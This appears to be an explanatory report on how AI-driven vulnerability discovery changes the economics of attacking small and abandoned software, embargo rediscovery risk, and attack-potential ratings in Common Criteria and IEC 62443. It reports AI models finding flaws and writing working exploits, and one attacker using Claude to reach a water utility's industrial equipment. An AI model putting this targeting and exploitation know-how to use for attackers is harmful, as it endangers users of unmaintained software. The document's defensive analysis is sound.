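Before anyone can find a flaw in a program, they have to learn how it works, and that takes about as long for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. If F is the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw and g is the average profit per user, the attacker breaks even at

N = F / g users.

In an example from Carlini and colleagues, F is only $1,000, and the attacker still needs at least several thousand users. If "several thousand" means 3,000, the attacker's profit averages about 33 cents per user, including the many who yield nothing. He would then lose more than $800 by attacking a program with 500 users.

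Honest researchers also had reasons to skip small programs. Large companies pay bug bounties, rewards for reporting flaws, that can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Small projects rarely have even an address for security reports, and finding flaws in them brings little recognition. Researchers also saw little point in protecting software that attackers ignored. Bounties still favour popular software. In early 2026, Wordfence (2026), a company that protects WordPress sites, offered a 30% bonus for serious flaws in software with at least 30,000 installations, and another bonus that required at least 1,000.

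The least examined code was also the least attacked, and its simplest mistakes stayed in place. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models should find many mistakes in programs that would take a person too much effort to search but are practical for a model, because no human ever had a reason to look.

### Two hundred browser extensions

Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to Google's browser. They picked 200 at random from the top 1,000 in each of the store's 18 categories, discarding any with 1,000 users or more, or with too much code for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read at once. They then gave the model each extension's code and asked it to report any flaws.

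The researchers tested all 54 extensions flagged by the model by hand and confirmed flaws in 19, or 35%. Three were high severity and 16 were medium. All were forms of cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code inside a web page the victim has open. One extension described images for its users, and a maliciously crafted image could make it run an attacker's code.

Another extension fetched its settings from a web address that belonged to its developer. Whoever controlled that address could change what users saw on any page, including their bank's. Users had chosen to trust the developer, but he had stopped maintaining the extension and let the address's registration lapse, so a stranger could have bought the address and attacked everyone who still had the extension.

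The researchers wrote to the contact address of every affected extension. One developer replied and fixed the flaw, and the others never answered.

Running the model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension and $90 per high-severity flaw. At 33 cents per user, an attacker who spends $90 instead of $1,000 breaks even with 270 users instead of 3,000. An extension with under 1,000 users can easily have 270.

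But the $270 doesn't include the researchers' time. The model couldn't build working exploits, so people had to find out which reports were true. Suppose a criminal checks only the 13 reports of high-severity flaws, spends 45 minutes on each, and values his time at $1,000 a day. Each real flaw then costs him about $500, and he needs 1,500 users, more than any of these extensions had. Carlini and colleagues also judged the attack unprofitable. They noted that companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of only $501 for this kind of flaw, so one that reaches a few hundred people can't be worth much. (A bounty is only a rough guide to what a criminal would earn.)

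In early 2025, then, the cost of checking still protected small programs, although searching them had become cheap.

### Agents that test their own findings

That protection was already weakening by the summer. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rated the published evidence of what AI agents can do unaided on real software. They date the first agent to find and confirm flaws without help, with mostly correct results, to around June 2025. Another matched the accuracy of experts in August. In October 2026 a system running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, produced reports on one company's code, and 94.5% of them were true. These are mostly results that somebody chose to publish, so the typical agent is probably worse.

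An agent checks a finding by installing the program on an isolated machine and trying the attack. In *Plug 'n' Pray*, Neef (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 do this with WordPress plug-ins, which add features to a site. The agent looked for plug-in activity logs that outsiders might be able to read. It reported 81, of which Neef confirmed 79 by hand; the other two reports contained small inaccuracies. The average cost was 91 cents per plug-in, including testing, compared with the 2025 cost of $1.35 per extension without testing.

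Checking whether a log file exists is easier than checking for most flaws, and the study covered only the 300 most-installed plug-ins. Outsiders could not access any of the files unless a site's owner had changed a setting. This is reassuring for popular plug-ins, but Neef leaves less popular ones to future work.

Researchers from two security companies, TrendAI and CHT Security, built a system that looks for flaws in WordPress plug-ins and confirms them by attacking a test copy. The system found more than 300 critical, previously unknown flaws in 72 hours, at about $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*. The automatic tests removed over 80% of the false alarms.

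| Search | Cost per serious flaw | Users needed at 33 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' example | $1,000 | 3,000 |
| Browser extensions in 2025, with checking by hand | about $500 | about 1,500 |
| Browser extensions in 2025, model only | $90 | 270 |
| WordPress plug-ins in 2026, tested by the agent | $20 | 60 |

Steven Yu of TrendAI warns that the $20 figure wouldn't hold for better-written software. The system also stalls when an attack needs a working payment account or a code sent to a phone. His team still checked every flaw by hand, at 30 to 60 minutes each, or at least 150 hours in total, twice as long as the scan. A criminal can skip most of that work because a false alarm only leads to a failed attack, whereas a researcher who reports one wastes a volunteer's time.

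Models also need the tests because they reason badly about small details. *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), a guest article published by Sucuri, describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to review dozens of plug-ins. The model once described a permission check that wasn't in the code. It also rated one database flaw as very likely exploitable, but the attack failed because the plug-in's developer had forgotten to undo a change that WordPress makes to incoming text.

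### Reviewing the popular programs first

Honest reviewers still start with popular software, although searching for flaws has become cheap. Austin Ginder runs a company that hosts WordPress sites and says he is not a security researcher. His anchor.host article, *My AI Security Pipeline for WordPress Plugins*, describes auditing 918 versions of plug-ins and themes (add-ons that change a site's design) in a week with a $200-a-month AI subscription. That is about five cents per audit, not counting the work of proving that a finding is real.

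Ginder has audited every plug-in with at least 500,000 installations. Among those with 1,000 to 10,000, he has audited 368 of 2,766, or 13%. His list includes only the 5,000 most popular plug-ins, while WordPress's official catalogue has more than 60,000. Starting with the most popular makes sense for him, because each audit protects more sites. But an attacker looking for flaws that nobody has fixed can start with the least popular.

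A guest author at Sucuri searched plug-ins for flaws, with honest intentions, and confirmed 16, most of them previously unreported. In choosing which plug-ins to examine, he found the time since the last update more useful than the number of users. He would rather examine one with 600 installations and no update for two years than one with 200,000 that its developer updated last week. To help with the choice, he built a public website that lists plug-ins by popularity, maintenance and known flaws. Criminals can use it too, though they could collect the same facts themselves.

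Larger programmes also favour popular software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the company's search as covering "widely used" open-source projects. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in AI credits for open-source security, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists fixing flaws in widely used projects as the first purpose of the credits. Another purpose is to automate scanning and patching, which could eventually help smaller projects.

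Bounties are unlikely to redirect this effort. Ginder earned about $550 in May from a company that had accepted ten of his reports, two of them about critical flaws. He says the same work would have earned him nothing in June under the stricter rules that followed. Cheap AI searches had produced more reports than the companies wanted to pay for.

### Which programs are exposed

The best data on neglected code come from WordPress. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counts 11,334 new flaws in WordPress software in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. Plug-ins accounted for 91% of them. The WordPress core, which far more people examine, had six, all minor.

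Paid plug-ins get less scrutiny than free ones because researchers can't simply download the code. When Patchstack concentrated on them in 2025, it judged 76% of the flaws it confirmed to be usable in real attacks. It also recorded three times as many flaws under attack in paid components as in free ones. Patchstack sells protection against such attacks, and looking harder at paid plug-ins will have raised both figures. Even so, the figures give no reason to think a plug-in is safe because few people have read its code.

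Large programs also contain small ones, because programmers usually include a package somebody else wrote rather than write their own code to read a common file format or open an encrypted connection. Most users of the finished product have never heard of the package. Anthropic's models found flaws, for example, in libexpat, which reads a common data format called XML and is built into the programming language Python, and in libssh2, which other programs use for secure file transfers. After a package's maintainer fixes a flaw, the maker of every product that contains the package must also issue an update. If one of those makers has gone out of business, its customers keep the flaw.

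Some neglected products once had many users and a company maintaining them. Manufacturers stop issuing updates for a device after some years, often long before it breaks. In a fact sheet on the website of IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting cyber-crime, American and British agencies warn that state hackers exploit routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways that no longer receive updates. These hackers did not need AI, but with it less skilled attackers can search the same devices for flaws, and any they find will stay unfixed.

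In-house tools are among the software with the fewest users. A program that a company's staff wrote to approve invoices may have 40 users, all in one building. An exploit for it works against only that company, so an attacker can't reuse the work of understanding it on other victims. That protected it from anyone but a determined enemy. An agent that studies each network afresh doesn't need to reuse the work if each study costs only a few dollars. Flaws in such tools also have no CVE number, so neither EPSS nor CISA's list covers them. But the company has the code and the right to change it, which makes these tools much easier to repair than a stranger's abandoned plug-in.

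AI is also adding to the amount of unreviewed code. People who can't program now describe the software they want and let a model write it, a practice known as vibe coding. Patchstack reports that web agencies generate new plug-ins on demand this way, but gives no figures. A customer can see that a booking calendar works, but can't tell whether it lets strangers read the bookings.

Programs with only one user each can still share a mistake if the same model or service produced them. In 2025 an engineer at a competitor of Lovable, an AI service for making web applications, checked 1,645 websites that people had built with it. He found that 170 let outsiders read data about their users because their database permissions were badly set. An attacker who knows what to look for can check thousands of such sites automatically, just as they could check copies of one popular program.

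### When nobody can issue a fix

The usual remedy for a flaw is a patch. If the maintainer has gone, there will be none, however clear the report is.

Martin Alderson writes on his blog that in early 2026 he asked Claude to suggest abandoned programs that people still used, and chose an old web application. Claude's first findings were false alarms. When he had it run the program and test its ideas, Claude took about five minutes to find a flaw that gave complete control of the server and write a working exploit. He estimates that thousands of servers were exposed. He wrote to the project's security address, and three weeks later nobody had replied.

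Even when software still has a developer, reported flaws often go unacknowledged or unfixed. Patchstack found that 46% of the WordPress flaws of 2025 had no fix when they were made public. It also reports that in 2024 more than half of the plug-in developers it notified did not patch in time. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635. The other 1,452 had no answer, although many of those reports were recent and some maintainers may only have been busy.

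From January 2027, Anthropic will pass a vulnerability report to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not respond for 15 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will then publish the flaw when the normal deadline runs out. If the program is abandoned, attackers are more likely to read about the flaw and learn where to look than users are to read about it and learn that they should stop using the program.

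A US directive of February 2026 orders civilian federal agencies to find network devices that no longer get security updates and replace them within 12 to 18 months, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices*. The order applies whether or not anyone has found a flaw in a particular device. This is sensible, because someone will sooner or later find a flaw in a device that can never be repaired. But 18 months is a long time to leave such a device facing the internet, and a small firm may not know that its router is out of support.

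An owner who can't remove a program can try to block attacks before they reach it. But in a test by Patchstack, which sells a more specific alternative, web hosts' general defences stopped only 26% of attacks on WordPress flaws. If the software is open source, the owner can instead have an AI agent repair the local copy. Lbath and colleagues conclude that publicly available agents can write patches unaided and that most of these patches hold up, though each still needs checking. The owner then has to maintain the program, which is reasonable for a company with programmers but a poor fit for a business without them, such as a guesthouse.

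Alderson expects that internet providers will have to disconnect vulnerable servers in large numbers. Providers already cut off some computers that criminals have hijacked. Disconnecting a server that has done no harm is a much bigger step, and its owner might depend on it. A hosting company that warns its own customers and sets a deadline could do this more easily than a government.

### Whether a flaw matters if only 500 people use the program

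A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that defenders with limited time should protect the software that millions use, because attacks on small programs will do little damage. If criminals make 33 cents from each of a crossword program's 500 users, they earn about $165. The argument holds for the crossword program, provided that the program can't reach anything else on its users' computers.

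Ignoring software because it has few users is a mistake when those users are administrators. If 500 administrators use a program and each manages 200 computers, a flaw in it may expose 100,000 machines. The same applies to devices at the edge of a network. SANS quotes CISA as saying that attackers favor these devices for their "extensive reach into an organization's network" and their connections to the systems that control who can log in. The helpdesk flaws used against DIVD also provided a route to its other services. Zhuo and colleagues add that defenders are less likely to notice an attacker who enters through a barely maintained component.

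Counting installations also understates the number of people at risk, because each installation can expose all of a website's customers. A plug-in that runs on 600 shops with 5,000 customers each could expose three million people. Some of the flaws that the guest author at Sucuri found would have let an attacker run code in an administrator's browser, read private data without logging in, or take over accounts. For a package inside a larger product, the number of people who installed it by name is an even poorer measure of how many are at risk.

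Small programs also account for many installations in total. Neef's 300 plug-ins make up about three quarters of all installations from WordPress's official catalogue. The remaining quarter is roughly 80 million installations across tens of thousands of plug-ins. Each plug-in may be unimportant to the internet as a whole, but a site's owner has to worry about every one the site uses. If a site runs 20 neglected plug-ins and each has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw (an invented figure), there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

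There is still little evidence that attackers have moved to rarely used programs in large numbers. Two of the ten flaws that Patchstack blocked most often in 2025 were in LiteSpeed Cache, a plug-in that runs on millions of sites. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between a flaw's publication and the first attack had not noticeably changed by late 2026. But both measurements start from known flaws, so they miss attacks on programs that nobody watches, as do the official counts of exploited flaws.

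## Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed

Most honest researchers who find a flaw tell only the software's maker. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after the maker has released a fix or a deadline has passed. Security staff call this period of secrecy an embargo, and Lbath and colleagues say it usually lasts 90 days.

An embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. That was a reasonable assumption when few people could find flaws and there was far more code than they could read.

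### From private report to publication

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how this worked at curl. A researcher filed a report on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where only the researcher and curl's seven-person security team could read it. Someone usually answered within an hour. The team then spent hours to days testing the claim, and dismissed most reports. If the flaw was real, they agreed with the researcher on its severity and wrote a patch. They usually published the details together with the release that contained the fix.

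The deadline exists because some makers would otherwise leave a report unanswered for years. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them on to makers, allows 120 days. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows seven days from when a fix is ready, or 14 in exceptional cases, for testing and large roll-outs.

Makers tend to use the time they are given to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A finder who held to a 90-day deadline would often have published the flaw before a fix was available.

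### Nobody but us

Spy agencies keep some flaws secret for much longer so that they can break into foreign computers, betting that nobody else will find the same flaws. This leaves their own citizens exposed to anyone who does. American officials call a flaw that only their side can use "nobody but us", or NOBUS. The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep secret and which to report to the maker.

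The decision to share a flaw or keep it secret depends heavily on the likelihood of rediscovery, when a second party finds the same flaw independently. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to share one.

### Two estimates from 2017

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits for RAND, an American think tank. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. CyberScoop reported that the share was 40% after 14 years. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would have produced 56%, so the flaws that survive the early years are probably harder to find than the rest.

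The other estimate is higher, though lower than the figure people often quote. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often different parties reported the same flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android or the encryption library OpenSSL. The first version, from July 2017, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year (abstract in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, 2017). In October they corrected it to 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Many of the supposed duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own testing machines or from one person reporting twice. The revision also dropped a thought experiment behind the claim that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year.

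The two studies measured different things. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* counted a rediscovery only if the second finder's discovery became public. A foreign spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet would not appear in the figures, so 5.7% may be too low. Herr and colleagues looked at popular software in which many researchers were hunting for the same flaws, often for money, so their rate is probably too high for most other programs. Their rate is the share of flaws that ever got a second report, not a yearly rate, and for Chrome and Android more than 60% of those reports came within a month of the first.

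### The risk over an embargo

Suppose that other people find a given flaw at an average rate of λ times a year, and that their searches are independent of one another and of the first finder's. The chance that at least one of them finds it within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt).

RAND's figure of 5.7% a year corresponds to a rediscovery rate of λ = −ln(1 − 0.057), or about 0.059 per year. The chance of rediscovery during a standard 90-day embargo (0.247 years) is therefore about 1.4%. If finders become 20 times as productive, λ rises to 1.17 and the chance rises to about 25%.

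| Time kept secret | Chance of rediscovery at RAND's rate | At 20 times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 2% |
| 14 days | 0.2% | 4% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 25% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 69% |
| 7 years | 34% | over 99.9% |

Reports to some projects have grown about that much. Curl received three or four a week in the summer of 2025 and about ten a day during one bad week in October 2026, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that submissions to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. But most reports don't describe a real vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of published flaws rose only 2.3-fold in 2026, and multiplying RAND's rate by 2.3 gives a 90-day risk of about 3%. That estimate is probably too low, because maintainers can confirm and publish only a limited number of flaws a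 month. The true average may be anywhere between 3% and 25%.

Whoever finds a flaw second isn't necessarily an attacker. Two research teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, and both reported it.

### When everyone asks the same models

The formula's weakest assumption is that searches are independent. Two people who run the same model on the same code will often find the same flaw. Even different models are trained on much the same published material, so if one finds a flaw, the others are more likely to find it than an average flaw.

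Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) give a way to measure this in *HoF-Bench*. They work for AISLE, whose AI searches code for flaws, and they had ten cheap models look for 95 published flaws that it had found, with four passes each. The best model found 65. When the models had a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If each model's successes had been spread at random, the expected number of flaws found by all ten would have been about 0.2, and the expected number missed by all ten even smaller.

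An average risk therefore obscures two groups of flaws with very different risks. To use invented rates, if a quarter of AI-found flaws have a 90% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days and the rest have a 3% chance, the average is about 25%, which is far from the rate for either group. In AISLE's test, 18 of the 21 flaws that every model found were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in programs written in C, the language of much of the internet's older infrastructure.

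The models had an advantage in this test, because Simecek and colleagues told them which files to examine. Models did worse in a harder test reported in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026). Three models looked for six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, with three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in five of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. Six flaws are a small sample, but the result suggests that in May 2026 an embargo could still protect flaws that only the strongest models had found. With open-weight models some months behind, that protection wouldn't last long.

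### Duplicate reports and broken embargoes

Since May 2026, the Linux kernel documentation has required anyone who finds a bug with AI's help to "treat it as public". The documentation says that, in the security team's experience, several researchers find the same bug at once, "often on the same day". Tom's Hardware quotes Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, as writing that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". A private list makes the duplication worse, since researchers can't see what others have already reported. The kernel team has published no count of duplicates, but it reads all the reports and is well placed to notice them.

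The clearest failure of an embargo came in October. Lbath and colleagues write that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and that attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves, or they may have learned of it through a leak, since the three parties and PHP's developers all knew about it.

A hint about a flaw may be enough for an attacker with a good model to exploit it. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in a web library he helps maintain. The flaw let outsiders read files they shouldn't. Minutes after he posted the fix for public review, requests that fitted the flaw exactly appeared in his own server's logs. That might be a coincidence, since automated scanners try similar requests on every server all day. More worryingly, his own AI agents could work out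 how to exploit the flaw from only a rough description.

Still, there is little sign that criminals are routinely finding embargoed flaws. If they were, they should be using more of them before publication. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. In every year from 2022 to 2026, between 24% and 30% of these flaws were on the list by the day they were published, with no trend. However, attackers may use a flaw for months without anyone noticing.

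### The load on maintainers

Embargoes also depend on somebody having time to handle the reports. ISC maintains BIND, software that translates website names into internet addresses. In May, ISC was sorting reports at more than ten times its historic rate, according to its *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026). It postponed its next major version as a result. Fewer than 10% of the reports were valid, according to *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026). BIND's developers had worked through 130 reports from outsiders and still had 500 findings of their own to check.

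Bad reports have also ended some bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. Curl closed its bounty at the start of 2026 after a stream of worthless AI-written reports, and its policy is now never to offer a reward. The flood in October came anyway, so money can't have been the main reason for it. Špaček and colleagues blame the prestige of being credited with a CVE number.

Many of the newer reports are accurate but unimportant, which makes them harder to deal with than nonsense. For example, curl received 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner in the autumn, after the project had asked for a scan. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers initially judged that five were minor vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't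 asked for the scan, other people would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

How finders select and send their reports seems to affect how many flaws get fixed. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send reports to outside maintainers. Maintainers had fixed between 58% and 94% of the flaws from programmes that chose their reports carefully, but only 5% to 26% from those that sent them in bulk. The comparison is rough, because bulk reports did badly before language models too and the programmes differ in other ways. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes one careful programme, a trial by GitHub and Microsoft that cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

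Each privately reported flaw has to be kept secret until it is fixed. When Anthropic's backlog contains thousands of unfixed reports, someone else will almost certainly rediscover at least one of the flaws.

### The case for shorter secrecy

On 26 October 2026, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity flaws in public from the start, keeping only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the flood of reports was the only reason. More than 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, so the change removes most of the secret work. He hopes outsiders will help judge reports and check fixes. They already do this, but too late. Whenever curl announces a set of flaws, many people use AI tools to search for similar mistakes nearby and for gaps in the fixes.

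Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, wants other projects to do the same. He argues that secrecy makes every step of a repair harder. Volunteers can't store the fix in the public code, run the project's usual automatic tests on it or ask the usual reviewers to review it. They also have to remember who knows what about each secret flaw. In his experience, most embargoes leak because somebody forgets a step. He also points out that open-source licences include no promise of fixes, so volunteers don't owe anyone this work.

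Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He taught new colleagues that they owed researchers a prompt answer in return for their insight and silence. He now thinks neither is scarce. Attackers can ask their own model to find flaws, and picking out the real ones is as much work for them as for defenders.

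### The case against it

The main objection to publishing a flaw before it is fixed is that this tells everyone, including people who would never have searched for it, while even careful users have no patch to install. Protection can also lag after a patch exists. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

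Suppose a flaw takes 90 days to fix in private, with the high rate of rediscovery, 20 times RAND's. Only a quarter of such flaws get a second finder before the fix, so averaged over all of them, a second finder knows about each flaw for about 12 days. If the maintainers publish at once, everyone knows about the flaw until they fix it. By this rough calculation, publishing at once reduces exposure only if it cuts the repair time to fewer than 12 days, even assuming, pessimistically, that every second finder is an attacker. If others find the flaw on the same day as the first finder, however, secrecy gains almost nothing and any faster repair is worthwhile.

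Fixing the flaw quickly in private is better than both. At the same high rate, if the maintainers fix a flaw in 14 days, a second finder knows about it for about a third of a day on average. Chrome's developers come close to this speed. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 the developers' median time to fix reports that credited an AI system was 16 to 26 days.

Curl still keeps serious flaws secret until they are fixed. In the autumn it received a report of only its third high-severity flaw since 2021. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project brought its next release forward by a few weeks and revealed no details until then. He admits that handling lesser flaws in public gives attackers slightly more time to use them, but sees no way to avoid this. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the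 age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process built on people and trust.

The kernel project compromises by making the bug public but withholding the reproducer, the test that triggers it. This keeps a ready-made attack from people with no skill and no good AI model. If Madhavapeddy's experience is typical, it does less to stop anyone who has such a model. Attackers can also build exploits from the published fix.

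Deciding which flaws to keep secret by their severity is sensible because it limits the harm if the decision is wrong, but severity doesn't measure how likely others are to find the flaw. A project could estimate that by running a few cheap models on the faulty file. In AISLE's test, twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, or about 70 cents per flaw tested. If the models find the flaw easily, the maintainers should assume that others know about it and hurry the fix, whatever the deadline. If the models miss it, there is some reason to think the flaw will stay secret until it is fixed, though a stronger model may still find it.

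Spy agencies could apply the same test to the flaws they keep, and they have more reason to. The zero-days in RAND's collection lasted 6.9 years on average between discovery and publication. If flaws were rediscovered at 20 times the rate RAND found, hardly any of ordinary difficulty would stay private that long. Some would still stay secret, because agencies can use flaws that are too awkward for others to find or exploit. Trey Herr told CyberScoop in 2017 that a high rate of rediscovery was a reason for governments to keep fewer flaws or examine each one harder, and that argument is stronger now. Theft can also end the secrecy. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks a worm called WannaCry used one of the flaws to disable computers in British hospitals.

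## Counting on the skill and labour an attack requires

Maintainers often use a flaw's severity rating to decide how to handle it, including whether to keep it private and how soon to fix it. CVSS lowers its score a little when an attacker has to prepare for each target. Other rating systems depend much more on attackers' limits. Some add up the skill, time and equipment an attack takes, and others define levels of protection by the kind of attacker each level should stop.

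### Points for effort

Governments and banks often require products such as smartcards and firewalls to be certified under Common Criteria, an international standard under which a laboratory examines a product and tries to break it. Enough effort will break almost anything, so the laboratory needs a rule for which attacks count. The Common Criteria evaluators' handbook, *CEM:2022* (2022), has evaluators calculate the "attack potential" each attack requires by adding points for five factors.

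| Factor | Fewest points | In between | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and exploit the flaw | Up to a day: 0 | A week: 1; a month: 4; three months: 10 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
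| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke kinds: 9 |

An attack that scores up to 9 points is rated "Basic", 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate" and 20 to 24 "High". The product's maker chooses one of five levels of vulnerability testing, and the product fails if any successful attack scores below the minimum for that level, which is 10 points at levels 1 and 2, 14 at level 3, 20 at level 4 and 25 at level 5. A product can therefore pass even though the laboratory knows how to break it, provided that breaking it is hard enough.

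Suppose an expert can break a product in a month with standard equipment and less than a day's access to it. The attack also requires restricted information, such as a manual the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. The table shows how the score changes if AI takes over some of the work.

| Who attacks, and how | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
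| An expert, in a month | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 (Moderate) |
| A proficient person with a public AI model, in a week | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 (Basic) |
| A layman with a restricted AI model, in a day | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |
| A layman with the same model after its public release, in a day | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 (Basic) |

The product passes at levels 1 to 3 with 14 points but fails at every level with 8, even though it has not changed.

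The third row applies the handbook's rule that equipment is bespoke if its distribution is controlled, as with some "very sophisticated software". Claude Mythos Preview fitted that description in April 2026, when only about 50 organisations had access to it. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Such an attack earns no points for time and few or none for expertise, so its score would depend heavily on how hard the model was to obtain. Open-weight models have been matching the hacking ability of the best closed models after six to seven months, while a Common Criteria certificate is usually valid for five years.

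A layman who succeeds in a day is an extreme case. The Anthropic staff could at least program, and an unfamiliar smartcard is harder to study than open-source code. But CyberScoop reports that AISI found in tests that Mythos Preview made both non-experts and apprentice-level users more capable and narrowed the gap between these lower grades of expertise.

### What the evaluators didn't write down

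The handbook says that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. It also says that an attack takes less expertise once someone has released an easy-to-use tool for free. When a laboratory evaluates a product built from certified parts, it can normally skip flaws that were public before those parts were evaluated, but it must look again at any that new technology has made much easier to exploit. An evaluator could therefore give an AI-assisted attack a low score without waiting for a new edition.

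Certificates that laboratories have already issued are a bigger problem. FMV, the defence agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, says that a level 2 evaluation would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator has no duty to report them. If AI has since lowered some of those attacks from 14 points to 8, there may be no record of them, and somebody would have to repeat the analysis.

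Evaluators using the handbook can rate the access factor "none", which means that the attack can't succeed in practice, however skilled the attacker is. Even this rating can depend on how fast the attacker works. In one of the handbook's examples, an attack on a key takes two weeks, but the owner changes the key every week. An attacker who needed only two days would have most of the week left to use the key.

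The points system also suits single flaws better than combinations of them. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, Jeremy O'Donoghue (2026) describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that used four flaws. Finding each flaw would score only 6 to 8 points under a related scheme for smartcards, but together they gave the attacker complete control. He notes that successful remote attacks on such protected areas are rare and that nearly all combine several flaws. Combining flaws takes skill and painstaking work, but according to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote a web browser exploit that combined four.

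No standards body appears to have published tables revised for AI. At GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices, O'Donoghue chairs a group that is designing ratings better suited to software. His slides from May 2026 list "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the things that affect how long an attack takes, but they contain no new point values. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) is meant only to correct errors, inconsistencies and missing entries in the 2022 documents.

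### Levels that describe the attacker

IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, defines its security levels by the type of attacker each should withstand. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* gives the definitions, and LMU's lecture notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), describe the typical attacker at the top level. The standard also has a level 0, which has no requirements.

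| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

The owner of a plant decides which attackers to expect, sets a target level for each part of the plant, and installs the protections the standard lists for that level. This works if the four properties rise together, as they used to. Attackers who understood industrial systems had usually spent years learning about them and had a strong reason to attack one.

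With AI, these properties no longer have to occur together. The man who broke into the Monterrey water utility wasn't after its industrial equipment, which puts his motivation at level 2 or below. But Claude recognised the route to that equipment, which gave him part of what the standard means by skills specific to industrial systems. A plant that chose level 2 because no specialist had a reason to attack it may have chosen too low a level, even though it judged people's motives correctly.

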